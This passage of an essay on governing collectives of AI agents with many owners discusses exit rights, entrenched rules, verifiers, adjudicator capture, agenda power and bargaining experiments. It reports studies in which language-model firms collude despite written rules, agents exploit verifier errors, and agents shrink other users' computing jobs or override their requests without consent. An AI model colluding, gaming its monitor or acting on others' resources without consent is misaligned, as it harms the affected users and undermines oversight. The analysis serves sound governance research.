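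Unlike a Moloch exit, copying does not divide assets. The new tokens were worth something only because enough users and developers moved, so a small minority leaving by itself might have ended up with a perfect copy and no other users. The leavers also decided who would get a balance on the copy, without giving their opponents a vote. Leavers could still lose the assets they left on Steem. In May 2020 Steem's new operators seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, including those of prominent Hive supporters.

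Agents can copy code, rules and public records even more easily than Steem's users could, so a collective should let departing principals take their data in a usable form. This meets only a small part of those principals' needs, because agents cannot copy a computing cluster, a bank balance or a building.

### When exit disciplines a majority

An exit right can protect a minority by limiting what it loses, even if the majority doesn't care whether it stays. Suppose belonging to the collective is worth 10 more to each member of B than leaving with a share of the assets. B's members will accept losses of up to 10 each and leave if they expect to lose more. Their total loss is then at most 300, compared with 480 if they cannot leave.

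Changing the majority's behaviour is harder. A can pass the seven ordinary proposals and one of the high-stakes proposals without driving B out, because each member of B then loses exactly 10. Passing the other two would bring A another 120 but make B leave. A will therefore hold back only if it would lose more than 120 from B's departure. B may be worth that much if it supplies a third of a shared cluster, but a group that contributes little gains little influence by threatening to leave.

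Exit gives the most power to those who contribute the most. A company that provides half the computing capacity can threaten to withdraw it whenever it loses a vote, which amounts to an unlimited veto. A notice period would help limit this power by giving the others time to replace the capacity.

Exit drains common funds if early leavers receive more than their fair share. Suppose a group of 100 members has 500 in cash and a computing contract that cost 500 but would sell for only 200. If departing members receive 10 each in cash, the first 50 take all of it, and the remaining 50 are left with a contract worth 4 to each of them. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave first, as in a bank run. Agents could withdraw all the cash in seconds, before any principal knew there was a problem.

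To reduce this danger, the collective could pay departing members a proportional share of each asset, or base their payment on what the assets would actually sell for. It could also process each week's exit requests together, so that being faster brings no advantage. Principals should confirm a departure themselves, since an agent that leaves by mistake may not be able to rejoin on the same terms.

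An exit right gives a minority very little protection if the members cannot divide the resource and have no good alternative. A tenant who dislikes a building's temperature can escape it only by giving up the office. If ten laboratories pool their machines to train one large model, a laboratory that leaves with a tenth of the machines may be unable to train anything comparable. In such cases a permanent minority still needs protection within the common decisions, because the majority knows that the minority has nowhere better to go.

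## Entrenched rules and their enforcement

An entrenched rule is one that ordinary votes cannot change. Such a rule can prevent the majority from choosing certain outcomes, which may protect a minority that cannot leave, has no veto and expects to lose every vote, as long as someone reliably enforces the rule.

In the running example, suppose an entrenched rule forbids any proposal that would cause a principal a loss of more than 2. It blocks the three high-stakes proposals, which would each cause B's members a loss of 3, and allows the seven ordinary ones. The total is 210, the best that voting could achieve. Decoy proposals can exhaust a limited number of vetoes, but they don't help A against a rule that applies to every proposal. However, A could split each high-stakes proposal into three parts that each cause a loss of 1. A limit on each principal's total loss would prevent this, but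 the result would then depend on where the limit is set.

| Entrenched rule | What A passes | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal may cost anyone more than 2 | Seven ordinary | +420 | −210 | +210 |
| Same rule, but A splits the high-stakes proposals | All ten | +600 | −480 | +120 |
| Nobody may lose more than 5 overall | Five ordinary | +300 | −150 | +150 |
| Nobody may lose more than 7 overall | Seven ordinary | +420 | −210 | +210 |
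| Nobody may lose more than 10 overall | Seven ordinary, one high-stakes | +480 | −300 | +180 |

These limits protect every principal, so any one of the 100 could stop a proposal by proving a large enough loss. Most useful changes hurt somebody, so a strict limit would block many of them unless the winners could compensate the losers.

### What to entrench

Ghoroghi proposes two tiers of rules for a building. In an office block example, the ordinary rules include a summer temperature band of 21 to 26 degrees, which the tenants' agent may relax by one degree in return for payment. An entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28 degrees in occupied rooms. It protects occupants who take no part in the bargaining, some of whom tolerate heat badly. Someone must still decide on the figure, which Ghoroghi calls a political choice.

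In Chilton and Versteeg's (2025) data for 1946 to 2018, new constitutions with many rights went with worse protection in practice than those with fewer. The number of rights may not be the cause, since governments that do not intend to keep their promises are freer to make more of them. Chilton and Versteeg also found evidence, including a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, that the public thinks adding rights has no downside. A collective may be tempted to entrench many more rules for the same reason.

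Brown (2018), in *The Role of Constitutional Features in Judicial Review*, found that American state supreme courts strike down more state actions where the constitution is longer and more detailed, because the detail leaves less room for policy. They also strike down more where the constitution is rarely updated. AI agents may make thousands of decisions a day, so they would constantly run into the limits set by a detailed constitution.

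This favours entrenching only a few protections, such as a minimum share of the common resource, the right to vote, access to the records and a right of appeal. A minimum share of computing time should also remain suitable for longer than a fixed number of hours.

### Who may amend the rules

In Ghoroghi's scheme, the parties bound by an ordinary rule can change it by consent. Changing an entrenched rule requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. Each class can therefore veto changes to the constitution.

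How much this helps a minority depends on how the collective defines the classes. Ghoroghi's parties have different roles, such as owner, operator and occupant. If 100 laboratories sharing a cluster formed one class that consented by majority vote, A's 60 members would decide for everyone and B would have no protection.

The amendment procedure needs protection too, or a majority can repeal the safeguard first, as Fidesz did with Hungary's four-fifths requirement. In software, anyone with administrator access may also be able to edit the rules without a vote. Ghoroghi would keep the rules under version control and record every amendment. A collective could also make the system reject any new version not signed by someone B has chosen.

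### Blocking a breach

Enforcement can make a breach impossible or punish it afterwards. Ghoroghi's example shows the first method. At 13:20 on a summer day, an agent for the electricity grid asks the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The building has 60 seconds to commit.

1. The operator's agent proposes running the cooling water three degrees warmer. This would save 150 kilowatts and earn a larger payment.
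2. An independent verifier, which uses a simplified thermal model of the building, predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, with a margin of error of one degree.
3. The upper figure, 28.5 degrees, is above the ceiling, so the command never reaches the equipment.
4. The agent submits a milder plan that cools the building beforehand. The verifier predicts 26.9 degrees, or 27.9 at the upper edge, and accepts it 47 seconds after the grid's request.

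A fine would have come too late to help anyone in an overheated room. A computing cluster could also prevent violations in advance by having its scheduler reject any job that would push a principal below its guaranteed share.

Blocking works only if the verifier can detect the breach in time. Ghoroghi would leave the building's carbon limit to later audits, because one afternoon adds little carbon and the forecasts are uncertain. Agents that kept exceeding the limit would lose reputation and could eventually be excluded.

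The verifier can also be wrong, as Ghoroghi acknowledges. The one-degree margin is illustrative, and real margins are often larger. With a two-degree margin, the verifier would have rejected the second plan too, and the building would have lost a deal that was probably harmless. If the stated margin is too small, the verifier will approve plans that overheat the rooms. Agents may also learn where the model is inaccurate and exploit those errors.

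Ghoroghi's remedies are public error margins, a log of every decision, appeals to human adjudicators, and compensation when the verifier's error caused a refusal. An appeal would take far longer than 60 seconds, so it could lead to compensation for a lost deal but would come too late to save it. The scheme is a research proposal that nobody has yet tested in a building.

Prediction errors, like agents' voting errors, are most dangerous to a permanent minority when they consistently go in one direction for that group. Suppose the model's predictions are two degrees too low for the top floor and two degrees too high for the ground floor. Its average error would be zero, but if B's offices were on the top floor, B's members would overheat even though the log listed every plan as passing. An auditor should therefore compare predictions with measurements separately for each group.

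### Punishing a breach

The best experiment on punishment comes from a simulated market. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much of two goods to produce. The firms could not talk to each other, but they could collude by each leaving one good to the other. The experiment used three models in six pairings and compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

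- No rules: the firms simply tried to maximise profit.
- Written prohibition: the firms' prompts also contained rules against collusion.
- Monitored sanctions: a program checked public production figures against fixed thresholds. It could issue warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, then a suspension. Firms that returned to competing could reduce their penalties.

| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitored sanctions |
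|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written prohibition did not reliably improve the average score, which worsened from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings, but the threat of them was not enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

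The program's thresholds and the collusion score both relied on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. Firms that found another way to limit competition could have escaped both. Average total profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, which suggests a real change in behaviour, but the fines may account for part of the fall. The firms also received a notice of their status every round, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the fines and the notices.

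Even so, this is good evidence that agents may ignore a written rule when breaking it is profitable, and that monitored penalties can change what they do. It is not evidence about minority protection, because the firms did not vote and no group was outvoted. Neither firm could change the program that fined it, whereas a majority in a collective might be able to change such a program.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence is that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least the gain from the breach. In the running example, A gains 60 from forcing through a high-stakes proposal, so if the chance of a penalty is 80%, the fine must be at least 75.

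The fine's effect also depends on who receives it. If it goes into a treasury that all 100 principals own equally, A's members own 60% of it, so their net loss is only 30 of the 75. The fine would have to be 187.5 to deter them. Paying the 75 to B instead avoids this problem and covers most of B's loss of 90.

### A charter that seemed to work

An earlier simulation, *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025), found a large benefit from written principles. It modelled a society of 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. The agents had fictional traumas, fears and hidden agendas. Over ten legislative sessions, they faced a 40% budget shortfall and later a water shortage.

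Some runs had only basic, weakly enforced rules. In others, the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister contained a charter with instructions to ensure minority participation, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. A third set added an AI mediator that looked for compromises. A program scored power-seeking by searching the agents' speeches and bills for language about actions such as suppressing opponents or bypassing the legislature.

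| Arrangement | Power-seeking score | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
| Charter, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter and mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The charter halved the score, whereas the prohibition in the market experiment had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the score measures what agents say. An agent whose prompt tells it to respect minorities will probably stop talking about banning them, however it votes. The market experiment measured production, and its firms earned more by breaking the rule.

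Srinivasan and Patapati also note that they used only a few runs for each arrangement. They did not report whether any minority lost less under the charter, and more policies can mean more defeats for whoever opposes them. The result supports including written principles, which take little effort to add, but a minority would be unwise to depend on them.

### AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, offer the most detailed design for agents with many different owners. Its rules are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out their own terms. They form three tiers:

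- Foundational contracts define who takes part, the purpose of the economy and its hard limits. Only humans can change them.
- Meta-contracts set the procedures for making rules, doing the work and settling disputes. Humans write these too, and agents cannot amend them.
- Operational contracts set the tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Agents propose them and vote on them.

Ruan and Zhang also separate three kinds of power. Agents legislate, software carries out the contracts, and human adjudicators can freeze an agent or order penalties. A permanent record links every agent to a human owner, who is liable for its misconduct.

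This separation restrains agents better than it restrains a majority of owners. Before an approved proposal takes effect, a program checks its budget, the capabilities it requires, the separation of powers and the consistency of its tasks. None of these checks concerns who benefits, so A could vote to give its own members all the paid work. Another rule limits any single producer to about 63% of the tasks, but A's 60 members could split all of them equally and each have less than 2%.

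One safeguard against collusion could harm a minority. The system flags agents that rank the options too similarly, and it can delay a proposal if a flagged bloc has enough votes to affect the outcome. B's 30 members want the same things, so their agents will probably rank the options alike, and the system could wrongly flag them for collusion.

Ruan and Zhang's main claim is that if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the whole collective will serve human interests. They concede that a majority of owners acting in bad faith could capture the legislature. But a permanent minority can also be harmed without bad faith. In the running example, B loses 480 even though every agent in A serves its owner faithfully and no owner breaks a rule.

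The paper describes a planned experiment and has no results beyond pilots with five agents. The main test would use 200 agents over 200 rounds, with a simulated adjudicator that follows fixed rules. One planned measure is the number of dissenting proposals that reach the ballot and win more than 10% of first preferences, so a minority could do well on it and still lose every decision.

### Capturing the adjudicators

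Any rule that needs interpretation gives power to whoever interprets it. AgentCity's panel would have at least five human adjudicators, and preferably seven. Nobody whose account is linked to a participating agent could adjudicate, and no one could be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type. Each adjudicator would deposit a stake, which two thirds of the panel could take away for misconduct.

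Ruan and Zhang estimate the cost of bribery from these deposits. With seven adjudicators, a briber would need five, whose deposits come to 71% of the project's value. They conclude that bribery would be irrational. On these figures alone, however, someone who could gain the project's full value would still profit, so the panel also needs a good chance of detecting bribes.

A majority that appoints the panel doesn't need to bribe it. Taking away the deposits of B's adjudicators requires five of the seven seats, so A could do it under the d'Hondt method, which gives it five, but not under the Sainte-Laguë method, which gives it four.

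Governments have captured courts in several ways. In 1990, allies of Argentina's president Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which let him appoint a majority. In Poland, President Andrzej Duda refused in 2015 to swear in judges whom the outgoing parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the new parliamentary majority filled their seats. The government then declined to publish some of the tribunal's rulings. In 2024 the next government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings because it considered the tribunal unlawfully composed, so the capture had left the court weaker even after the government changed.

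Courts may protect rights less than many people expect even when they are independent. Chilton and Versteeg (2018), in *Courts’ Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights*, present data suggesting that independent courts do not make governments more likely to respect constitutional rights. They offer four possible reasons:

- Politicians retaliate against courts that obstruct them too often.
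- Courts avoid major confrontations.
- Most rulings agree with what the majority wants.
- Courts are poorly equipped to deal with some violations, such as torture.

The first three reasons are especially bad news for a permanent minority. Graham and colleagues found a more encouraging result for courts and other constraints, but it concerned the survival of democracy, not what minorities lose. Landau's *Substitute and Complement Theories of Judicial Review* contrasts theories in which political support makes judicial review unnecessary with theories in which courts depend on outside support. If courts do depend on outside support, they will be least useful to a minority without allies.

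A majority of agents cannot ignore a scheduler that blocks its jobs in the way that a government can ignore a judge. This gives the majority more reason to capture the scheduler by replacing its model, changing its thresholds or controlling the data it receives. B should therefore have its own access to the measurements and a say in any replacement of the model.

Human adjudicators may also struggle to follow disputes between agents. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. Rost worries about a superintelligent governor whose performance people could not assess. A milder form of this problem could arise much sooner, if the evidence in a dispute is a log of ten thousand messages. Rules with a simple measurable test, such as a guaranteed share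 of computing time, give a human judge a better chance of spotting an error.

### Which rights change behaviour

Even if courts protect rights weakly, a right should fare better when someone else has the means to defend it. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2016) tests this idea on six political rights. It distinguishes individual rights from organisational rights, such as the right to form a union or a political party, which create groups with the incentive and means to defend those rights.

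For their 2020 book, *How constitutional rights matter*, they combined global statistics with survey experiments in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five countries. Their summary, *our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, gives the main results:

| Associated with better protection in practice | No such association |
|---|---|
| Forming unions | Free speech |
| Forming political parties | Freedom from torture |
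| Freedom of religion | Freedom of movement |
| | Education and healthcare |

Chilton and Versteeg explain the difference by pointing to two obstacles citizens face when a government violates a right. Citizens have to agree that a violation has occurred, and enough of them have to act together for the government to face consequences. A union or church can persuade its members that the government has violated their rights and assure them that others will join a protest. This can work even in countries without independent courts.

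The direction of causation is hard to establish, because countries with strong unions may be more likely to give them constitutional rights. In their earlier work, Chilton and Versteeg used a statistical method designed to reduce this bias, though no such method removes it completely. They also say that organised groups only slow down a determined government, and compare constitutional rights to speed bumps.

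### Defenders for scattered principals

Group B is fairly well placed to defend a rule because its 30 members have the same interests and know it. Other permanent losers may be scattered. For example, thirty small laboratories might each lose a little computing time every week without knowing that the others are losing it too.

Suppose a breach costs 30 minority principals 3 units each, and an appeal costs 10. None would appeal alone, since even a certain win would recover only 3. Together they could spend 10 to recover 90, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

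The simplest remedy is a permanent advocate that can read the logs and appeal on behalf of any principal. It would represent principals as a union represents workers. An entrenched rule should fix the advocate's budget, because otherwise the majority could cut it after the first successful appeal. The principals it represents should choose its head and be able to dismiss anyone who makes private deals with the majority.

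Agents could also help scattered principals organise. Each agent could report suspected breaches to a shared register, and software could combine similar complaints into one case. A clear numerical test would settle most arguments about whether a breach had occurred.

Principals could solve the second problem with conditional pledges. Each would promise to withhold its contribution until the collective repairs a confirmed breach, but only if at least 19 others do the same, so nobody would have to protest alone. Such pledges resemble the threat that makes a federation self-enforcing, and they work only if the majority needs what the minority contributes. As with leaving, principals should confirm the action themselves.

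Such institutions show little sign of developing by themselves. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) assessed OpenClaw, a large ecosystem of independently run agents, against 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of society. Ruan found public evidence for at most 19% of them, and found technical infrastructure but almost no active governance. The percentage depends on Parsons's list, which is debatable, but the lack of active governance is a serious gap on most views of what a collective needs.

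Even a well-organised minority has little power over a majority that owns the hardware. If A owns the cluster, it can switch the system off and restart it without the entrenched rule. The advocate could warn everyone and delay the change, but not stop it. B would be safer if an outside company ran the cluster under a contract with every principal, so that A could not restart the system alone.

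## Proposal power and deadlock

Voting rules, vetoes and entrenched limits determine which proposals can pass, but not who writes them or what happens if none passes. A minority with a strong veto can do as badly as one with no protection if its opponents control both the proposals and the outcome when none passes.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built the standard model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An agenda setter, such as a school board, proposes a budget. Voters can accept or reject it but not amend it, and if they reject it, the default outcome applies. The setter wants to spend as much as possible.

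Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. This voter accepts any budget at least as close to 100 as the default.

| Default budget | Largest budget that passes | Distance from the median voter's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 |

The setter can extract more when the default is worse. If the default is above 100, no larger budget can pass, so the setter keeps the default.

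Romer and Rosenthal draw the paradoxical conclusion from this that voters can be better off if the setter may spend some money without their approval. If every dollar needs their approval, the default is 0 and they end up with a budget of 200, compared with 120 if the setter can spend 80 without a vote.

Oregon school districts had to hold a vote to spend more than a legal limit based on their 1916 spending. For many districts, the default was therefore zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed at least the previous year's budget if voters said no. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this guarantee sharply limited school boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

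### A veto against a bad default

The same logic can make a veto worthless. In the running example, suppose B can veto anything, but only A can make proposals. A bundles its proposals with the renewal of the cluster's contract, so a veto also stops the cluster. The table assumes no side payments and that B accepts any package that is no worse for B than the default.

| Loss to each member of B if the package fails | What A can pass | Group A | Group B | Total |
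|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Seven ordinary proposals | +420 | −210 | +210 |
| 10 | Seven ordinary, one high-stakes | +480 | −300 | +180 |
| 16 or more | All ten | +600 | −480 | +120 |

In the last row, B has an absolute veto but still loses as much as it would under majority rule. The power to propose would be just as useful to B. If each member of A would lose 20 in a shutdown and only B could make proposals, B could demand up to 1,200 from A for keeping the cluster running.

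Many American states limit each bill to a single subject, partly to prevent packages like this. A collective of agents could do the same by voting on renewals separately. It could also let any principal make a counterproposal, but this does little for B while A stays united and can vote every counterproposal down.

### Agendas when majorities cycle

A setter has even more power if majority preferences cycle. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that when options differ in several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. A setter who controls the order of votes can therefore reach nearly any result, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

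Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with three voters and four options:

- The first voter ranks them Z, W, X, Y.
- The second ranks them X, Y, Z, W.
- The third ranks them Y, Z, W, X.

The default is Z, and the setter wants W. All three voters prefer Z to W. But Y beats Z by two votes to one, X beats Y, and W beats X, so the setter can reach W in three votes.

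Ali and colleagues show that looking ahead does not help voters if the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the last result. If the setter has to announce the order of votes in advance, farsighted voters can hold the result to X. But suppose the setter is free to choose as it goes and proposes Y in the first of three rounds. Voters can work out that accepting Y leads to W, while rejecting it leads to X because the setter still has two rounds in which to move from Z to Y and then to X. Two of the three voters prefer W to X and have no way to commit to keeping Z, so they accept Y.

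Given enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite option if every other option has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Dividing a fixed sum meets this condition. So does any decision to which the setter can attach side payments, unless someone has a veto. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

Dividing a cluster's hours is a problem of this kind, and agents that reason well about future votes would still be exposed to it. Control of the agenda could therefore be very valuable to a minority. B and C have 40 votes together, so an agenda setter from B would need 11 members of A, and could offer them extra hours at the expense of A's other 49 members. This works only if A's members each vote for their own gain. If they vote as a bloc, a setter from B can keep proposals off the ballot but cannot pass any of its own.

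The setter's power also depends on whether bargaining has a deadline. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which bargaining can continue indefinitely. In those models, the prospect of reconsideration severely limits the setter. A setter therefore has a reason to invent a deadline.

### Majority and unanimity in bargaining experiments

Real voters do not always behave as these models predict. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, put 48 Oxford students in groups of three and had each group divide £20. Each member proposed a division, the group voted on all three, and a random draw determined which vote counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students decided by majority and half by unanimity.

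First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. The two rules differed much more in the shares that proposals gave each member. In the last ten of the 15 periods, 78% of proposals under majority rule gave one member nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each member at least 30%.

Under majority rule, about half of the students' first proposals were equal three-way splits. This share fell below 15% as the students learned that they needed only one partner and could exclude the third person. AI agents may exclude someone from the start if they work out immediately that one partner is enough.

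Unanimity's protection cost only about 2% of the money in the first round here, because it added 17 failures per 100 proposals and each failure cost 10%. It costs more if delay does more damage. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, repeated the experiment with groups of three and seven, and made each failure cost half the money.

| First-round proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
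|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

In groups of three, unanimity cost an extra 7% of the money in the first round. In groups of seven under majority rule, 45% of proposals gave money to four people and nothing to the other three.

The two experiments support different explanations of why unanimity causes delay. In the earlier one, individuals were more likely to reject a low offer when they had a veto, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's idea that a veto encourages people to hold out. But in the later one, people in groups of seven who were offered less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and only 51% under majority rule. Unanimity may cause delay mainly because more people have to say yes, and instructing agents to be reasonable would not change that.

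Rigid turn-taking does not seem to explain the delay. Tremewan and Vanberg let people make proposals and vote whenever they liked, and unanimity was still slower. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of talk raised the risk that negotiations would collapse, yet groups still talked for longer under unanimity. People seem to consider how hard agreement is to reach when they choose a rule. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) found that groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decisions were costly to reach and members stood to lose little from decisions they opposed.

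Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, show that under unanimity a player's expected payoff always rises with its fallback, meaning what it gets if talks break down. Under majority rule, a better fallback can lower that payoff, presumably because a player with a good alternative demands more for its support and others leave it out. A minority that negotiates a generous exit right could therefore become a less attractive coalition partner.

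All these experiments understate the problem of a permanent minority. In Miller and Vanberg's experiments, the software formed new groups every period, so someone excluded in one period could be in the winning coalition in the next, whereas members of B would be excluded every time.

### One coordinator or many agents

Evidence about agents is newer and mostly concerns coordination without formal votes. Paliskara and colleagues ran 77 scenarios in four environments with up to five models. They compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives their results for two Claude models.

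| Task and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes before a release deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
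| Group orders and trips: one user's explicit request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The clinic figures cover cases where the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to 4 points or less for three of the five models. Without messages between agents, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 7% of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

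Larger teams did worse partly because most of their agents did nothing. In computing teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. Failures in the clinic often happened because agents didn't act on information they already had. Of the patients with scattered facts whom Opus 5 failed to book properly, 57% were handled by an agent that had every relevant fact.

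Other agents acted too freely. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than other runs of the same scenario. This is a problem for judging a collective by its total, because the improvement depended on losses to users who never agreed to them.

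In the group orders, at least one agent overrode the requesting user's wishes in 65% to 77% of runs. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached its context. A minority's objection could be missed in the same way, without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### Remedies for failed coordination

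What worked depended on the task:

- Computing budget: a team lead with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 beat the coordinator.
- Code releases: agents reached 97% of the best value when they had a lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item.
- Clinic: firmer instructions about booking raised success across all scenarios from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5.
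- Group orders: letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

Written house rules telling agents not to change another user's items without permission helped less than the block on unread messages. For Opus 5, the rules raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58%, but overrides still occurred in 73% of runs. For a collective that votes, the equivalent of the block would be software that keeps a ballot open until every voting agent has loaded the objections.

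In the running example, a coordinator that maximised the total would pass the seven ordinary proposals and drop the other three, so B would lose 210 instead of 480. But users would no longer have their own agents, so no agent would have the job of objecting for B if the coordinator underestimated B's losses or if A wrote its instructions. A team lead is a better compromise because every user keeps an agent, but the lead also sets the agenda by deciding whose work comes first. Paliskara and colleagues did not test what happens when a lead favours one group.

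### Agents that fail to settle

Agents can also fail to agree when their preferences don't conflict. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. A run ended when about 66% of agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

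In experiments by Berdoz and colleagues, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with every agent holding the same valid number. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of 4. Most failures were timeouts rather than agreements on an invalid number. Mentioning that some agents might be malicious cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were. When the researchers added a malicious agent, the success rate fell sharply.

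These are small models, and newer ones would probably do better. The task also had a rule for when to stop but none for choosing the number. A formal vote or a random draw among the starting numbers would have produced an answer in one round, so a collective has good reason to adopt an explicit decision rule even when its agents seem cooperative.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) tested whether agents with conflicting preferences could reach agreement. In the main games, 36 agents in a network had to agree unanimously on red or blue within 50 rounds. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if it chose the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree. GPT-5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games (72%), while six open models together did so in 165 of 2,160 (8%). People in comparable experiments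 succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions.

GPT-5.6-sol did well because it gave up its own colour sooner and followed the majority of its neighbours more closely. Yielding is sensible when it costs £0.05 and deadlock costs £0.15. But an agent with the same habit would represent a permanent minority poorly, because the minority would always be the side that yields. As with conformity on factual questions, a high rate of agreement does not mean the agents served their principals well.

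### Continuing the old budget

If a collective cannot agree on a new budget, it can keep the old one. This removes the threat of a shutdown, as in Oregon, and Belgium's caretaker governments operate under a version of this rule. But automatic continuation favours whoever did well under the old budget. If B received a poor share last year, A can refuse to negotiate and B will receive the same share again.

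Continuing an old budget can also favour whoever has the power to adjust it. President Javier Milei governed Argentina in 2024 and 2025 under an extended 2023 budget. Prices more than doubled in 2024, so the old amounts bought much less, and the president could choose by decree which to raise. A collective of agents could avoid this by continuing each principal's percentage share instead of a fixed amount, and by giving nobody sole power to make exceptions.

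### Shutting down

In the United States, many federal agencies must stop non-essential work if Congress has not approved their funding. Agencies mostly kept working through funding gaps until 1980, when the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, interpreted an old law more strictly. Congress did not vote directly to create this default. A default that depends on interpretation can therefore change without the agreement of those it affects.

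A government shutdown favours whoever suffers least from it or can blame the other side. In October 2025, US Senate Democrats withheld votes that a funding bill needed because they wanted to extend health-insurance subsidies. The resulting shutdown lasted 43 days. It ended when enough of them accepted the promise of a separate vote on the subsidies, and the extension then failed. The minority could block funding but could not get the policy it wanted, partly because the shutdown also hurt people the minority wanted to protect.

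Shutdowns also destroy value. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 35-day partial shutdown of 2018–19 permanently cost the economy about $3 billion. The executive has some discretion over which work counts as essential, so it can protect its own priorities. Among agents, whoever controls the scheduler could do the same by classifying its own jobs as critical.

### Deadlines and mediators

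A deadline can end haggling, but it also pushes much of the bargaining to the last moment. In experiments that Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published in 1988, many pairs reached agreement only in the final seconds. Late bargaining favours whoever can make the last proposal, and a fast agent could submit one when slower agents have no time to read it. Closing the list of proposals some time before voting ends would prevent this.

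A mediator can suggest compromises but cannot impose them, so the default still determines each side's bargaining power. If one side does well without an agreement, a mediator has little to offer the other. The mediator can also steer the result by choosing which compromise to draft. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, people preferred an AI mediator's draft statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the AI took dissenting views into account when revising its statements. The participants were looking for common ground in their opinions, which is easier than persuading a majority to give up computing time. Both sides should at least have to approve the mediator's model and instructions.

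### Lotteries

Random draws can make compromise attractive to both sides. Suppose A and B negotiate over all ten proposals. If they fail to agree, a draw among their 90 members determines whether the whole package passes. A wins this draw two thirds of the time, so its expected gain is 400 and B's expected loss is 320.

| What happens without agreement | Group A | Group B | Who prefers passing only the seven ordinary proposals? |
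|---|---|---|---|
| A decides by majority | +600 | −480 | Only B |
| The status quo continues | 0 | 0 | Only A |
| Lottery | +400 | −320 | Both |

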